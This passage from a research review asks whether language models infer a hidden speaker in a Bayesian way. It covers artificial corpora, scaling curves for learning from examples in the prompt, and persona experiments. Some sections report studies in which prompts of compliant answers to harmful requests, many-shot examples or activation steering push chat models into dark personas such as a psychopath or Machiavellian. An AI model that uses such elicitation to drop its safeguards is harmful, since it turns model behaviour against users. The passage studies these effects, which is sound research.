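Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues put ten sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Exact inference would ignore the order if the examples were exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally probable under each concept. In GINC they are not quite exchangeable, because entities tend to persist in the training documents. An ideal reader would therefore expect the test input to involve the same entity as the last example. Some of the variation may be correct inference about a prompt unlike the training documents. Separating it from error would require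 running the exact predictor on the same 24 orders.

In a version of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, the network was sometimes less accurate with a few examples in the prompt than with none, though accuracy could recover with more examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unusual structure initially interferes with the network's predictions. This fits the theory, since a jump between unrelated examples is more surprising when transitions are normally predictable.

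### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

GINC's concepts are patterns of grammar and content, while the hidden source in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia is the author. Type-A authors believe one set of statements, type-B authors believe a different set, and type-O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles lists ten statements by one author, and the three types are equally common. Andreas trained an LSTM with a 512-dimensional internal state on the articles without author labels.

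Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with a type-A author, 33% with a type-B author and 36% only with a type-O author. The network had learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A linear readout of the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy.

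An ideal reader might do no better than the network. If each token is one statement and the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, a type-O author will draw the first five statements from a single set in 1 article out of 16. Those five statements will look exactly like a type-A or type-B author's. A third of the authors are type O, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%. Under these assumptions, the network's state contained nearly all the information in the text about its author.

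The state also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the initial state to the average from type-A articles, 89% of the statements the network produced were type A and the rest were type O. However, the task was much easier than recognising a real author, because a single statement found only in the B set rules out a type-A author.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether a network carries a speaker's truthfulness over to a new subject. Every equation in their corpus starts with a token that names an agent. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, if these are addition and subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

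Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on equations written by seven agents, A to G, using four operators. Agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D to G used only three and ranged from D, untruthful about all three, to G, truthful about all three. In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none, so an agent's truthfulness about one operator was a good predictor of its truthfulness about the others. In the control version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap.

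The researchers then had the networks predict the answers of agents D to G with the fourth operator, and repeated the experiment ten times with different operators. In the version with consistent agents, the networks predicted true answers from G and false ones from D, with little variation between runs. In the control version there was no clear pattern, and the networks tended to predict false answers even from G. The agent most similar to G in that corpus used the false meaning of the fourth operator. G's record was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how traits were combined in the other agents.

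A related experiment used four agents and 8 to 20 operators. A linear readout of the network's state predicted whether the upcoming answer would be true, and it generalized better to new operators when the corpus contained a truthful persona.

Joshi and colleagues also looked at how the network reached its answers. On the held-out operator, linear readouts recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time. The corresponding figures for readouts trained to find the answer to an unrelated operation were only 45% to 48% and about 25%. The network therefore seemed to compute both answers and then select one based on the agent. Averaging over speakers would require both answers, but decoding alone doesn't show that the output depended on them.

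The arithmetic task is easier than reading real text because a token always names the agent who is speaking. The network did have to generalise to a new subject. Andreas's experiment did not test this, but its network had to infer the author from the text.

### From a few sources to thousands

A network can easily store three authors or five concepts. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, examined what happens when there are many more. Each source in their experiments is a vector $w$ of eight numbers, and each sequence contains up to 16 inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w^\top x$ plus noise. They drew $M$ vectors from a Gaussian distribution and used only those for training. The Bayesian predictor for this mixture averages the stored vectors, weighted by how well they fit the examples so far:

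$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w_i, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{j} (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For a new vector from the same Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression, which uses no stored vectors.

With up to about 64 training vectors, the network behaved like the stored-vector predictor and did badly on new vectors. With more training vectors, it became more like ridge regression. The effect of longer training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Training on more sequences made the network more like the stored-vector predictor below that threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, even though the stored-vector predictor would have had a lower training loss. With 32,768 training vectors, the network also matched ridge regression on new vectors halfway between two stored ones.

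Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was still using stored vectors but remembering them imprecisely. They built a predictor that replaced each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that worked best on new vectors. The network outperformed this predictor too. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

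Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, object to calling the result non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is Bayesian too, but its prior covers every vector that could have been drawn, not just those in the training data. They distinguish a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training sources, from a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution that those sources came from. They then treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

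$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - C$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training sources, and $C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate the penalty, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the resulting file sizes. The network's output should then be an average of the two predictions, with weights that depend on its training and not on the prompt.

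The formula has three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent inside $C$. With these fitted, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for regression. It did about as well for a task like drawing balls from urns, and matched the networks' predictions 92% of the time in a classification task.

According to this account, the simpler generalising predictor dominates early in training. The memorising predictor takes over later because its lower loss counts for more as training continues. The switch takes longer with more sources because the memorising predictor has more to store. Wider networks memorised more, as if they penalised complexity less.

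The two groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues, using the urn task, saw networks drift slowly toward memorising even with many sources. Both could be right if the outcome depends on the network's capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They found evidence of two thresholds. Between them, the network first generalises to new chains and later switches to memorising. Above the higher threshold, it can't reliably store any of the chains and keeps generalising.

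Gibson and colleagues also found different circuits for the two strategies. The network recognises a stored chain by pooling evidence from the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, which it uses to retrieve the transition probabilities. It predicts a new chain using an induction head that averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

### Recognising a speaker and estimating a new one

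Recognising a known source takes far less text than learning a new one. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate the difference for a corpus in which each topic is a list of $K$ word probabilities and each document contains words drawn independently from one of $D$ topics. A reader who knows the topics needs about $\log D$ nats of evidence to identify the right one. A reader faced with a new topic has to estimate its word probabilities. If $C_a$ is the number of times word $a$ appears among the first $t$ words, the best estimate is

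$$p(a \mid \text{text}) = \frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

After $t$ words on a new topic, the loss exceeds the lowest possible by about $(K-1)/(2t)$ nats per word when $t$ is large. If $K$ is 64 and each word provides about one nat of evidence against the wrong topics, choosing among 8,192 known topics takes about nine words, while reducing the extra loss on a new topic to 0.05 nats per word takes about 630.

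Storing the topics requires more training data than learning the counting rule. With $N$ training documents of $T$ words each, an ideal learner's extra loss from not yet knowing the topics exactly is about $D(K-1)/(2NT)$ nats per word. The number of training words must therefore be much larger than the number of word probabilities to learn. The counting rule doesn't involve the topics, so the data needed to learn it doesn't grow with the number of topics, $D$. If there are many topics, a network should learn to count first and recognise individual topics later. One-layer transformers followed both predictions, which had no fitted constants.

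A network trained on 32 topics did worse on a new topic than it would have by giving every word the same probability. Another, trained on 8,192 topics, did about as well on new topics as the counting rule. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a network will eventually specialise in its training topics as the corpus grows, unless its size or training budget prevents this.

The same distinction matters for a speaker new to the model. A model that can only choose between a polite expert and a troll will misidentify the foul-mouthed but truthful doctor from the earlier example as the troll. If a model instead estimates each trait separately by counting, then after forty typical sentences from the doctor, four with swearing and two with false claims, it predicts swearing in 5/42 of sentences (12%) and false claims in 3/42 (7%).

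But this model's prior contains no information about people. Before the first sentence, it predicts that half of all sentences will contain a false claim, and evidence that the speaker is careful in one respect doesn't change its predictions about any other. A better prior would allow new combinations of traits and still reflect which traits tend to go together. Agent G in the arithmetic experiment, for example, was a new speaker with a familiar pattern of behaviour.

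Theories differ on how far such generalisation can go. For tasks built from low-dimensional subspaces, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diverse training lets a model solve tasks that had zero probability in training. But Elmoznino and colleagues found that networks trained to learn in context can fit their prompts poorly and fail on new tasks.

### Common and rare sources in one network

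Real corpora contain both famous authors and people who wrote a single post. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. They began with three sources for each experiment. For each source, they averaged the network's internal state over long sequences and subtracted the overall average to get a task vector $\theta_k$. In the middle layers, the state $h_t$ at position $t$ was close to

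$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\nu$ depends on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1. These weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities of the sources as the sequence grew longer.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones, and the network's output moved toward what a Bayesian reader with those random weights as its posterior probabilities would predict. In the dice experiment, the divergence from that prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This intervention gives stronger evidence about the mechanism than decoding alone. The description fitted less well in the last layers of some networks.

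In a further set of experiments, three common sources made up 90% of the training data and a varying number of rare ones shared the other 10%. With many rare sources, the networks learned to predict entirely new ones too. The states they used for this were almost perpendicular to the task vectors of the common sources. Yan and colleagues suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context disappeared:

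| Experiment | Directions suppressed | Benefit lost on common sources | Benefit lost on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Perpendicular directions | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Perpendicular directions | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Perpendicular directions | 3% | 85% |

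A loss above 100% means that the network did worse than if it had ignored the context. The same network could therefore recognise common sources and estimate new ones, largely by separate means.

In these experiments, adding rare sources also reduced the amount of data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept that amount constant, the shift toward estimating new sources did not appear in the range they could test. Making the network wider only delayed the shift. These results agree with Cagnetta and Christensen's calculation, in which the number of training words per topic determines how well a learner can know that topic.

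Task vectors don't exist for every kind of source. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random digits and treated each string as a source. Predicting the next bracket requires tracking how much of the string has already appeared. The network's internal state kept a record of all the earlier brackets and never settled on a fixed vector for the source. Task vectors require a simple summary of the source, which might exist for a speaker's style but might not for a long argument or plot.

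### From artificial mixtures to web text

GINC contains about two million tokens for each concept, and each concept is only a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. Most people who write on the web leave far less text, and describing how they write takes far more than a hundred numbers. A large model can probably store a few prolific authors and familiar types of speaker, but it must treat most individuals as new combinations of traits. Yan and colleagues use a mixture of common and rare sources, which is closer to this situation than a mixture of five equal concepts. They also report a similar pattern of changing weights for three personas in a chat model.

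The thresholds don't apply directly to models trained on language. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. The same is true of speakers, so we can't infer much from a threshold of 16,384 independent vectors about how many speakers a model would need to see.

The artificial sources are also simpler than real ones. Dice and regression vectors are independent of each other, whereas people's traits are correlated. Only the arithmetic experiment was designed to test the effect of such correlations. Each sequence has a single source, and apart from GINC's prompts, the test sequences have the same format as the training data. These experiments show that a network can learn to infer a hidden source from training on prediction alone, but they do not show how reliably a large model does so when given quotations,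 changes of speaker or unusual prompts.

One compromise is to add a known speaker to a real corpus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted first-person reflections by an invented character into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, then trained three-billion-parameter models on it. They controlled what the character believed and when it appeared. But a special token preceded each reflection, so the models didn't have to infer when the character was speaking. The other speakers in the corpus were still unknown, so it is again impossible to calculate the exact posterior.

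## Measuring how large models update on evidence about a speaker

Researchers can't compare a large model trained on web text with an exact posterior. Instead, they fit curves of a Bayesian form to the model's answers, use the theory to choose prompts, or check for properties that a Bayesian forecaster must have.

### The Bayesian learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived how the predictions of a Bayesian reader should improve as a prompt grows. Let source $m$ have prior $\rho_m$ and give each example the probability $P_m$. The derivation treats all examples as equally informative, as if the prompt repeated one example $n$ times. The likelihood of the prompt under source $m$ is then $P_m^n$, and its posterior is

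$$p(m \mid n \text{ examples}) = \frac{P_m^{\,n}\, \rho_m}{\sum_j P_j^{\,n}\, \rho_j}$$

The posterior predictive averages $P_m$ with these weights, which adds one more factor of $P_m$ to the numerator:

$$p(\text{next example} \mid n \text{ examples}) = \frac{\sum_m P_m^{\,n+1}\, \rho_m}{\sum_m P_m^{\,n}\, \rho_m}$$

A real example contains many tokens and may be more or less informative than one idealised update. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply $n$ by an efficiency $K$. With one target source (+) and a single rival that stands for all the others (−), let $v_n$ be the posterior of the target after $n$ examples. The curve is then

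$$p(\text{next} \mid n) = v_n P^+ + (1 - v_n)\, P^-, \qquad \frac{v_n}{1 - v_n} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the prior probability that the speaker is a particular villain is 1%, and that the villain would give each of his typical answers with probability 0.9, while anyone else would with probability 0.3. With $K = 1$, each such answer triples the odds that the speaker is the villain.

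| Villainous answers in the prompt | Posterior of the villain | Probability of another villainous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The curve starts near $P^-$ because the villain's prior is small, and it levels off at $P^+$. A smaller prior delays the rise. Halving $K$ stretches the whole curve, so it takes eight examples to reach the value previously reached with four.

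The speed of the rise depends on $K \log(P^+/P^-)$, so a low efficiency can look like a small difference between the sources. The curve's height at each end helps to distinguish the two. If a model's answers cover only part of the curve, several combinations of prior, probability and efficiency may fit equally well.

### How well the curve fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial corpus with five equally common concepts. They compared it with a power law and a bounded power law, both from *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil and colleagues, 2024), and with a logistic curve. They measured error as the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities divided by the average observed probability.

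| Curve | Error when fitted to all the data | Error on the last 95% when fitted to the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |

All four curves fit the full data about equally well, but the Bayesian curve extrapolates best from the first 5%. This advantage depends on how the fit is done. To limit the number of adjustable terms, Arora and colleagues assumed that some of the probabilities $P$ were equal. Equating different ones gave an extrapolation error of 0.060, and fitting them all separately gave 0.182. When they used the first 10% of the data, the power law was more accurate than the Bayesian curve for networks with eight or more layers.

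The fitted terms matched what Arora and colleagues knew about the corpus. The five priors were roughly equal, with some noise, and efficiency was generally higher for longer examples. A good fit alone would not guarantee either result.

They then tested seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets. The datasets covered common-sense and logical reasoning, three personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and harmful requests followed by compliant answers. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as would fit. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

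These averages are weak evidence about speakers, because nearly two thirds of the Bayesian curve's total error came from the harmful requests. All the curves fitted the three personality datasets much better. The Bayesian curve had the lowest error in only one of the 21 combinations of model and trait, but in the other 20 its error was usually only slightly above the lowest.

Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference. They don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian, since curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. The advantage of their formula is that its terms have meanings, so they could ask, for example, whether a base model and its chat version differ in the prior or in the other terms.

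### Five personas and up to 128 examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* combines examples in the prompt with activation steering, another way of changing a model's behaviour. The researchers used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to answer whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the Assistant had answered as the persona would.

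The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, along with two chat models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the probability of the persona's answer directly from the model's output probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

The second method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations while it processes the prompt. The vector is the average of the activations for answers that match the persona minus the average for answers that don't. The strength $m$ scales the vector, and a negative $m$ pushes the model away from the persona.

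Their theory treats examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior. On a log scale, the two should therefore add:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{not persona} \mid \text{prompt})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $N$ is the number of examples. The terms $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence accumulates. The theory also assumes that the model's probability of giving the persona's answer equals the probability it assigns to the persona.

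Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more probable source:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, if $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an unsteered model reaches even odds after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1.5 to the log odds reduces this to 9, and steering that subtracts 1.5 raises it to 25. The log odds change smoothly, but near even odds a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's usual answer.

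For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. Each average covered 100 random prompts. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the answers at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The equation also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

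The correlation was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. For traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, it fell to 0.87. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards 50%, even in long prompts.

These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. It usually required only interpolation between steering strengths used in the fit, and every prompt length appeared in the fitted data. Unlike Arora and colleagues' test, it did not involve predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones. Many of the 725 averages also lie on a plateau near 100%, where any curve with the right upper limit does well. The crossover points are a stricter test because predicting them requires getting the steep part of the curve right.

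The S-shape is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. When a model chooses between two answers, its output layer uses this same S-shaped function to turn the difference between their scores into a probability, so any process that steadily raises the score of one answer will produce a similar curve. The additivity is more informative, since examples and steering could have interacted in many other ways. But the same equation can also be written as a regression with two inputs, which doesn't require hypotheses or posteriors.

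### Why later examples count for less

If a reader compares two fixed speakers and the examples are independent, the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$, so $\alpha$ should be zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred examples give only ten times as much evidence as one, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of what the first did. The efficiency $K$ in Arora and colleagues' formula can't produce this slowdown, because it discounts every example by the same factor.

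The belief-dynamics experiments don't explain $\alpha$, which the researchers adopted from earlier findings that a model's loss on the $n$-th example falls roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$, plus a constant. Adding up the $A/n^{\alpha}$ terms over $N$ examples gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$.

One possible cause is that the examples aren't independent. Many statements in a personality questionnaire nearly paraphrase each other. Someone who has agreed that rules are for other people will probably also agree that rules shouldn't get in the way of success, so the second answer adds little information and should be discounted. If this is the cause, prompts with more varied statements should give a smaller $\alpha$.

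The reader may also be considering more than two speakers. Suppose a reader is estimating how often this speaker gives the persona's answer, and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand. After $N$ such answers in a row, Bayes' rule gives the next one a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$, or odds of $N+1$ to 1. The log odds are 3.5 bits after ten answers and 6.7 bits after a hundred, so they less than double when the number of answers grows tenfold. This reader makes no mistakes and treats the answers as independent once the rate is fixed. A positive $\alpha$ may therefore show that the comparison between one persona and its opposite is too simple, and doesn't establish that a model underuses its evidence.

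Averaging over questions could also contribute to the apparent discount on later examples, even if each question follows an undiscounted curve. The model learns to answer the easy questions in character after a few examples, and further improvement in the average then comes only from the harder ones. The researchers note that their equation fits averages better than individual results. A model that allows for an unseen change of speaker would also give old evidence less weight.

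The network's design may also matter. According to Arora and colleagues, Anil and colleagues gave simple examples of how attention could produce power-law learning. Arora and colleagues doubt that these examples capture the real mechanism, because the examples predict a curve that levels off only at the upper end, and curves that level off at both ends fit real models better.

### Choosing the context with the theory

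If prompts work as evidence about a speaker, the theory should help in choosing them. Choi and Li used a likelihood ratio to choose examples, and three of these gave Llama 2 about the same accuracy as ten random examples (87.9%). Ten examples chosen this way gave 92.3%. Telling the model to adopt a named persona gave 53.9%, less than it scored without a persona prompt. A one-sentence description that the model wrote itself gave 74.9%.

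But the method's main version doesn't quite measure evidence for a persona. Choi and Li fine-tuned the copy that stood for the persona on the whole pool of statements, including those the persona would reject. The ratio therefore favoured statements specific to the persona's subject, whether or not the persona would agree with them. The prompt then supplied the persona's "Yes" or "No".

Choi and Li found that knowing which statements a persona would accept helped more than choosing carefully among them. When they used only accepted statements for both fine-tuning and the prompt, selecting prompt examples by likelihood ratio gave 93.1%, and selecting them at random gave 91.5%. The advantage of the likelihood ratio thus shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6.

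The same experiment helps rule out the simplest kind of copying. All three examples in these prompts had the answer "Yes", while half of the test statements called for "No". A model that repeated the answer it had just seen would have scored 50%.

A more sophisticated copier could still do well by reusing the answer to the most similar earlier statement, or by averaging the answers to several similar ones, as in the kernel regression account. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match, so accuracy would rise with prompt length and then level off. The copier's learning curve could look much like the Bayesian one without the copier representing a speaker.

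If models relied mainly on the nearest example, they should do better with examples chosen for their similarity to the test statement. Similar examples worked better than random ones on Llama 2 but slightly worse on Vicuna and GPT-J. The measure of similarity may have been poor, so this is only modest evidence against copying. A more informative test would be to give examples of one trait and then ask about another that tends to accompany it in people, because a model that only copies would have no answer to reuse. Joshi and colleagues found this kind of transfer in small networks trained on arithmetic. The persona experiments on large models described here took their examples and questions from the same questionnaire.

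Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, apply the theory to whole prompts. They want a prompt that makes some chosen behaviour as likely as possible. For a Bayesian model, the expected score of its continuation is

$$J(\text{prompt}) = \int \mu(\theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score if source $\theta$ writes the continuation. A good prompt gives most of the posterior to sources with a high $\mu$.

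They tested this on small transformers trained on two-symbol sequences, generated by biased coins or by chains in which each symbol depends on the one before. To estimate the prior, they had the network generate 5,000 long sequences without a prompt and counted the symbols in each. They could then search for prompts without running the network again. They compared this with a standard method that runs the network at every step and follows the gradient of the score.

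The Bayesian method had mixed results. One goal was to make the network trained on chains continue with four correctly balanced brackets. With prompts of six symbols, Baker and colleagues could check all 64 possibilities, and the more precise of the method's two versions found the best one in all ten runs. With 50 symbols, the method's prompts led to balanced brackets about 2% of the time or less, compared with 61% for the gradient method, so the search had missed good prompts. When the goal was to write like a chosen chain, the Bayesian method did better at both lengths for most targets.

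These networks come close to Bayesian inference because Baker and colleagues trained them on a known mixture. The researchers expect real transformers to fit the assumption "at best loosely". Their experiments show how to use the theory where it approximately holds, but they are not evidence that it holds for a large language model.

### Coin flips and invented patients

Falck and colleagues tested large models without choosing a curve or assuming much about the prior. Their first check follows from the martingale property. For instance, after 15 heads in 50 flips, a Bayesian forecaster who began with every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 16/52, or 31%, on both the next flip and the hundredth flip from now. A model fails this check if the share of heads drifts on average as it generates its own flips. Under the second check, a flip must be as informative about a distant later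 flip as about the next one.

The researchers gave the models 50 coin flips and compared the flips they generated with those of a reference Bayesian forecaster. When the models generated 25 flips, most passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they failed more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated from the reference forecaster in other versions of the experiment.

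The third task was closer to language. The prompt described 80 patients, half of whom, on average, would have a symptom. Patients with the symptom had a 70% chance of having the disease, and the rest had a 30% chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when they generated 40 more patients.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian forecaster's, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. These two models also did best on the consistency checks. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-3.

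*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Models start with biased expectations about coins, but broadly follow Bayes' rule as the prompt supplies more flips. Most of the deviation came from poor priors, and less from faulty updating. The two results are compatible, because a model can process given evidence fairly well and still drift when it generates more. Gupta and colleagues looked at how models respond to flips from a real source, while Falck and colleagues looked at what happens when models continue from their own flips.

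Drift can also arise easily over a long sequence. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might have a small chance of abandoning the task at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model will have abandoned the task in 22% of sequences after 25 steps and in 63% after 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers.

Both checks assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. The researchers designed the experiment to make that true, but web text gives a model trained on it little basis for that assumption. A list of zeros and ones on a web page may follow a pattern, change halfway through or give way to other text. A Bayesian forecaster who allows for a change of source will treat recent flips as better evidence about the next flip than about a distant one, and so will fail the second check. The failures therefore rule out exact Bayesian inference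 about a fixed coin, but the models could still be doing Bayesian inference about the kind of document they are given.

For speakers, order matters. What a person says in an argument depends on what came before, so the probabilities for the next sentence can differ considerably from those for the hundredth. But the test can still require that a model's own continuations leave its posterior unchanged on average. A researcher could ask a model whether a character would agree with a statement, then have it write many continuations and ask again after each one. If the question concerns something stable about the character, the average answer shouldn't change.

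Success at predicting coin flips is equally limited as evidence that a model can infer who is speaking. A coin's only unknown is its bias, and the probability of a flip is easy to calculate from it. To infer a speaker, a model must estimate how likely each of many kinds of people would be to say a given sentence, which may be the hardest part of the task. Long lists of random flips are also rare in ordinary text, so errors on them hardly affect the training loss.

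### A character known only from the story

Stories put the model closer to the situation the theory describes. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 short stories and scripts partway through and had six chat models play the main characters from there. The models normally received a written profile of each character's personality, relationships and goals. In separate runs, GPT-5.5 received only the character's name, location and factual memories, so it had to infer the personality from the story world and the scenes already played.

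At five points in each run, the researchers interviewed the characters in separate copies of the context, and another model graded the answers against the profile. When the prompt included the profile, all six models averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 on knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical character's scores did not decline. Without the profile, GPT-5.5 at first inferred the character from the story, but its answers moved away from the profile as the transcript grew.

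GPT-5.5 played the main characters in the new scenes. If the original author had written those scenes, they would have been further evidence about the character, and the match should have improved. If a model has learned the mixture exactly, the martingale property implies that its own words should not worsen the match on average. The theory alone therefore doesn't explain why the match got worse.

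One possible explanation for the decline is a small bias in each action. If GPT-5.5 makes a character slightly more cautious than the inferred personality implies, that action becomes part of the transcript. The next action is then based on evidence of a more cautious character, and the bias accumulates. The decline may have other causes, since characters can legitimately change during a story and the profile describes them only up to the stopping point. Zhang and colleagues report the decline for only one model.

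Their comparison of individual decisions supports the idea of a bias. At each important choice, they removed the profile, kept everything else the same and recorded what the model did. In about three quarters of cases, the profile supported this default action. When the two conflicted, five models followed the profile 54% to 68% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash followed it 36% of the time. When a profile called for crossing a line, such as by threatening or deceiving someone, five models followed it 79% to 87% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 64% of the time.

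Zhang and colleagues describe these results with a product of two factors:

$$p(\text{action}) \propto q(\text{action}) \times w(\text{action})$$

The factor $q$ measures how strongly the profile calls for an action in the current situation, and $w$ measures how readily the model itself produces that action. Suppose a character would make a threat 80% of the time and wait 20%, but $w$ is half as large for the threat as for waiting. The character will then make the threat only 67% of the time.

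In the posterior predictive, a detailed profile should reduce the weight of all other speakers, and therefore their influence on the action, almost to zero. The influence of $w$, however, doesn't shrink as the evidence for the character grows. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to organise their measurements and haven't shown that the models compute it. If the formula is roughly right, no amount of evidence about a character will make the model act entirely like that character.

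If a model had learned to continue stories as their authors do, its continuations should vary as much as the originals. On a seven-point mood scale, the original continuations had a standard deviation of 2.11 at the last of the five places where mood was rated, while the six models' standard deviations ranged from 0.72 to 1.11. The original authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the models' 240 versions ended with a goal achieved. The models' stories were generally calmer and left more unresolved, even with the profiles. Since Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, their results can't show whether this narrowing began in pretraining or post-training.

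## Evidence from inside the network

A Bayesian reader and several simpler processes produce nearly the same learning curve, so learning curves can't show whether a model infers a speaker. Researchers can test this more directly by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. If a model has a posterior over speakers, researchers should be able to find it in the activations, and changing it should change what the model writes.

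### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of a network's activations. A causal intervention changes the activations while the network runs to measure the effect on its output. Andreas used a probe to read out author types in the artificial encyclopedia, and activation steering is an intervention.

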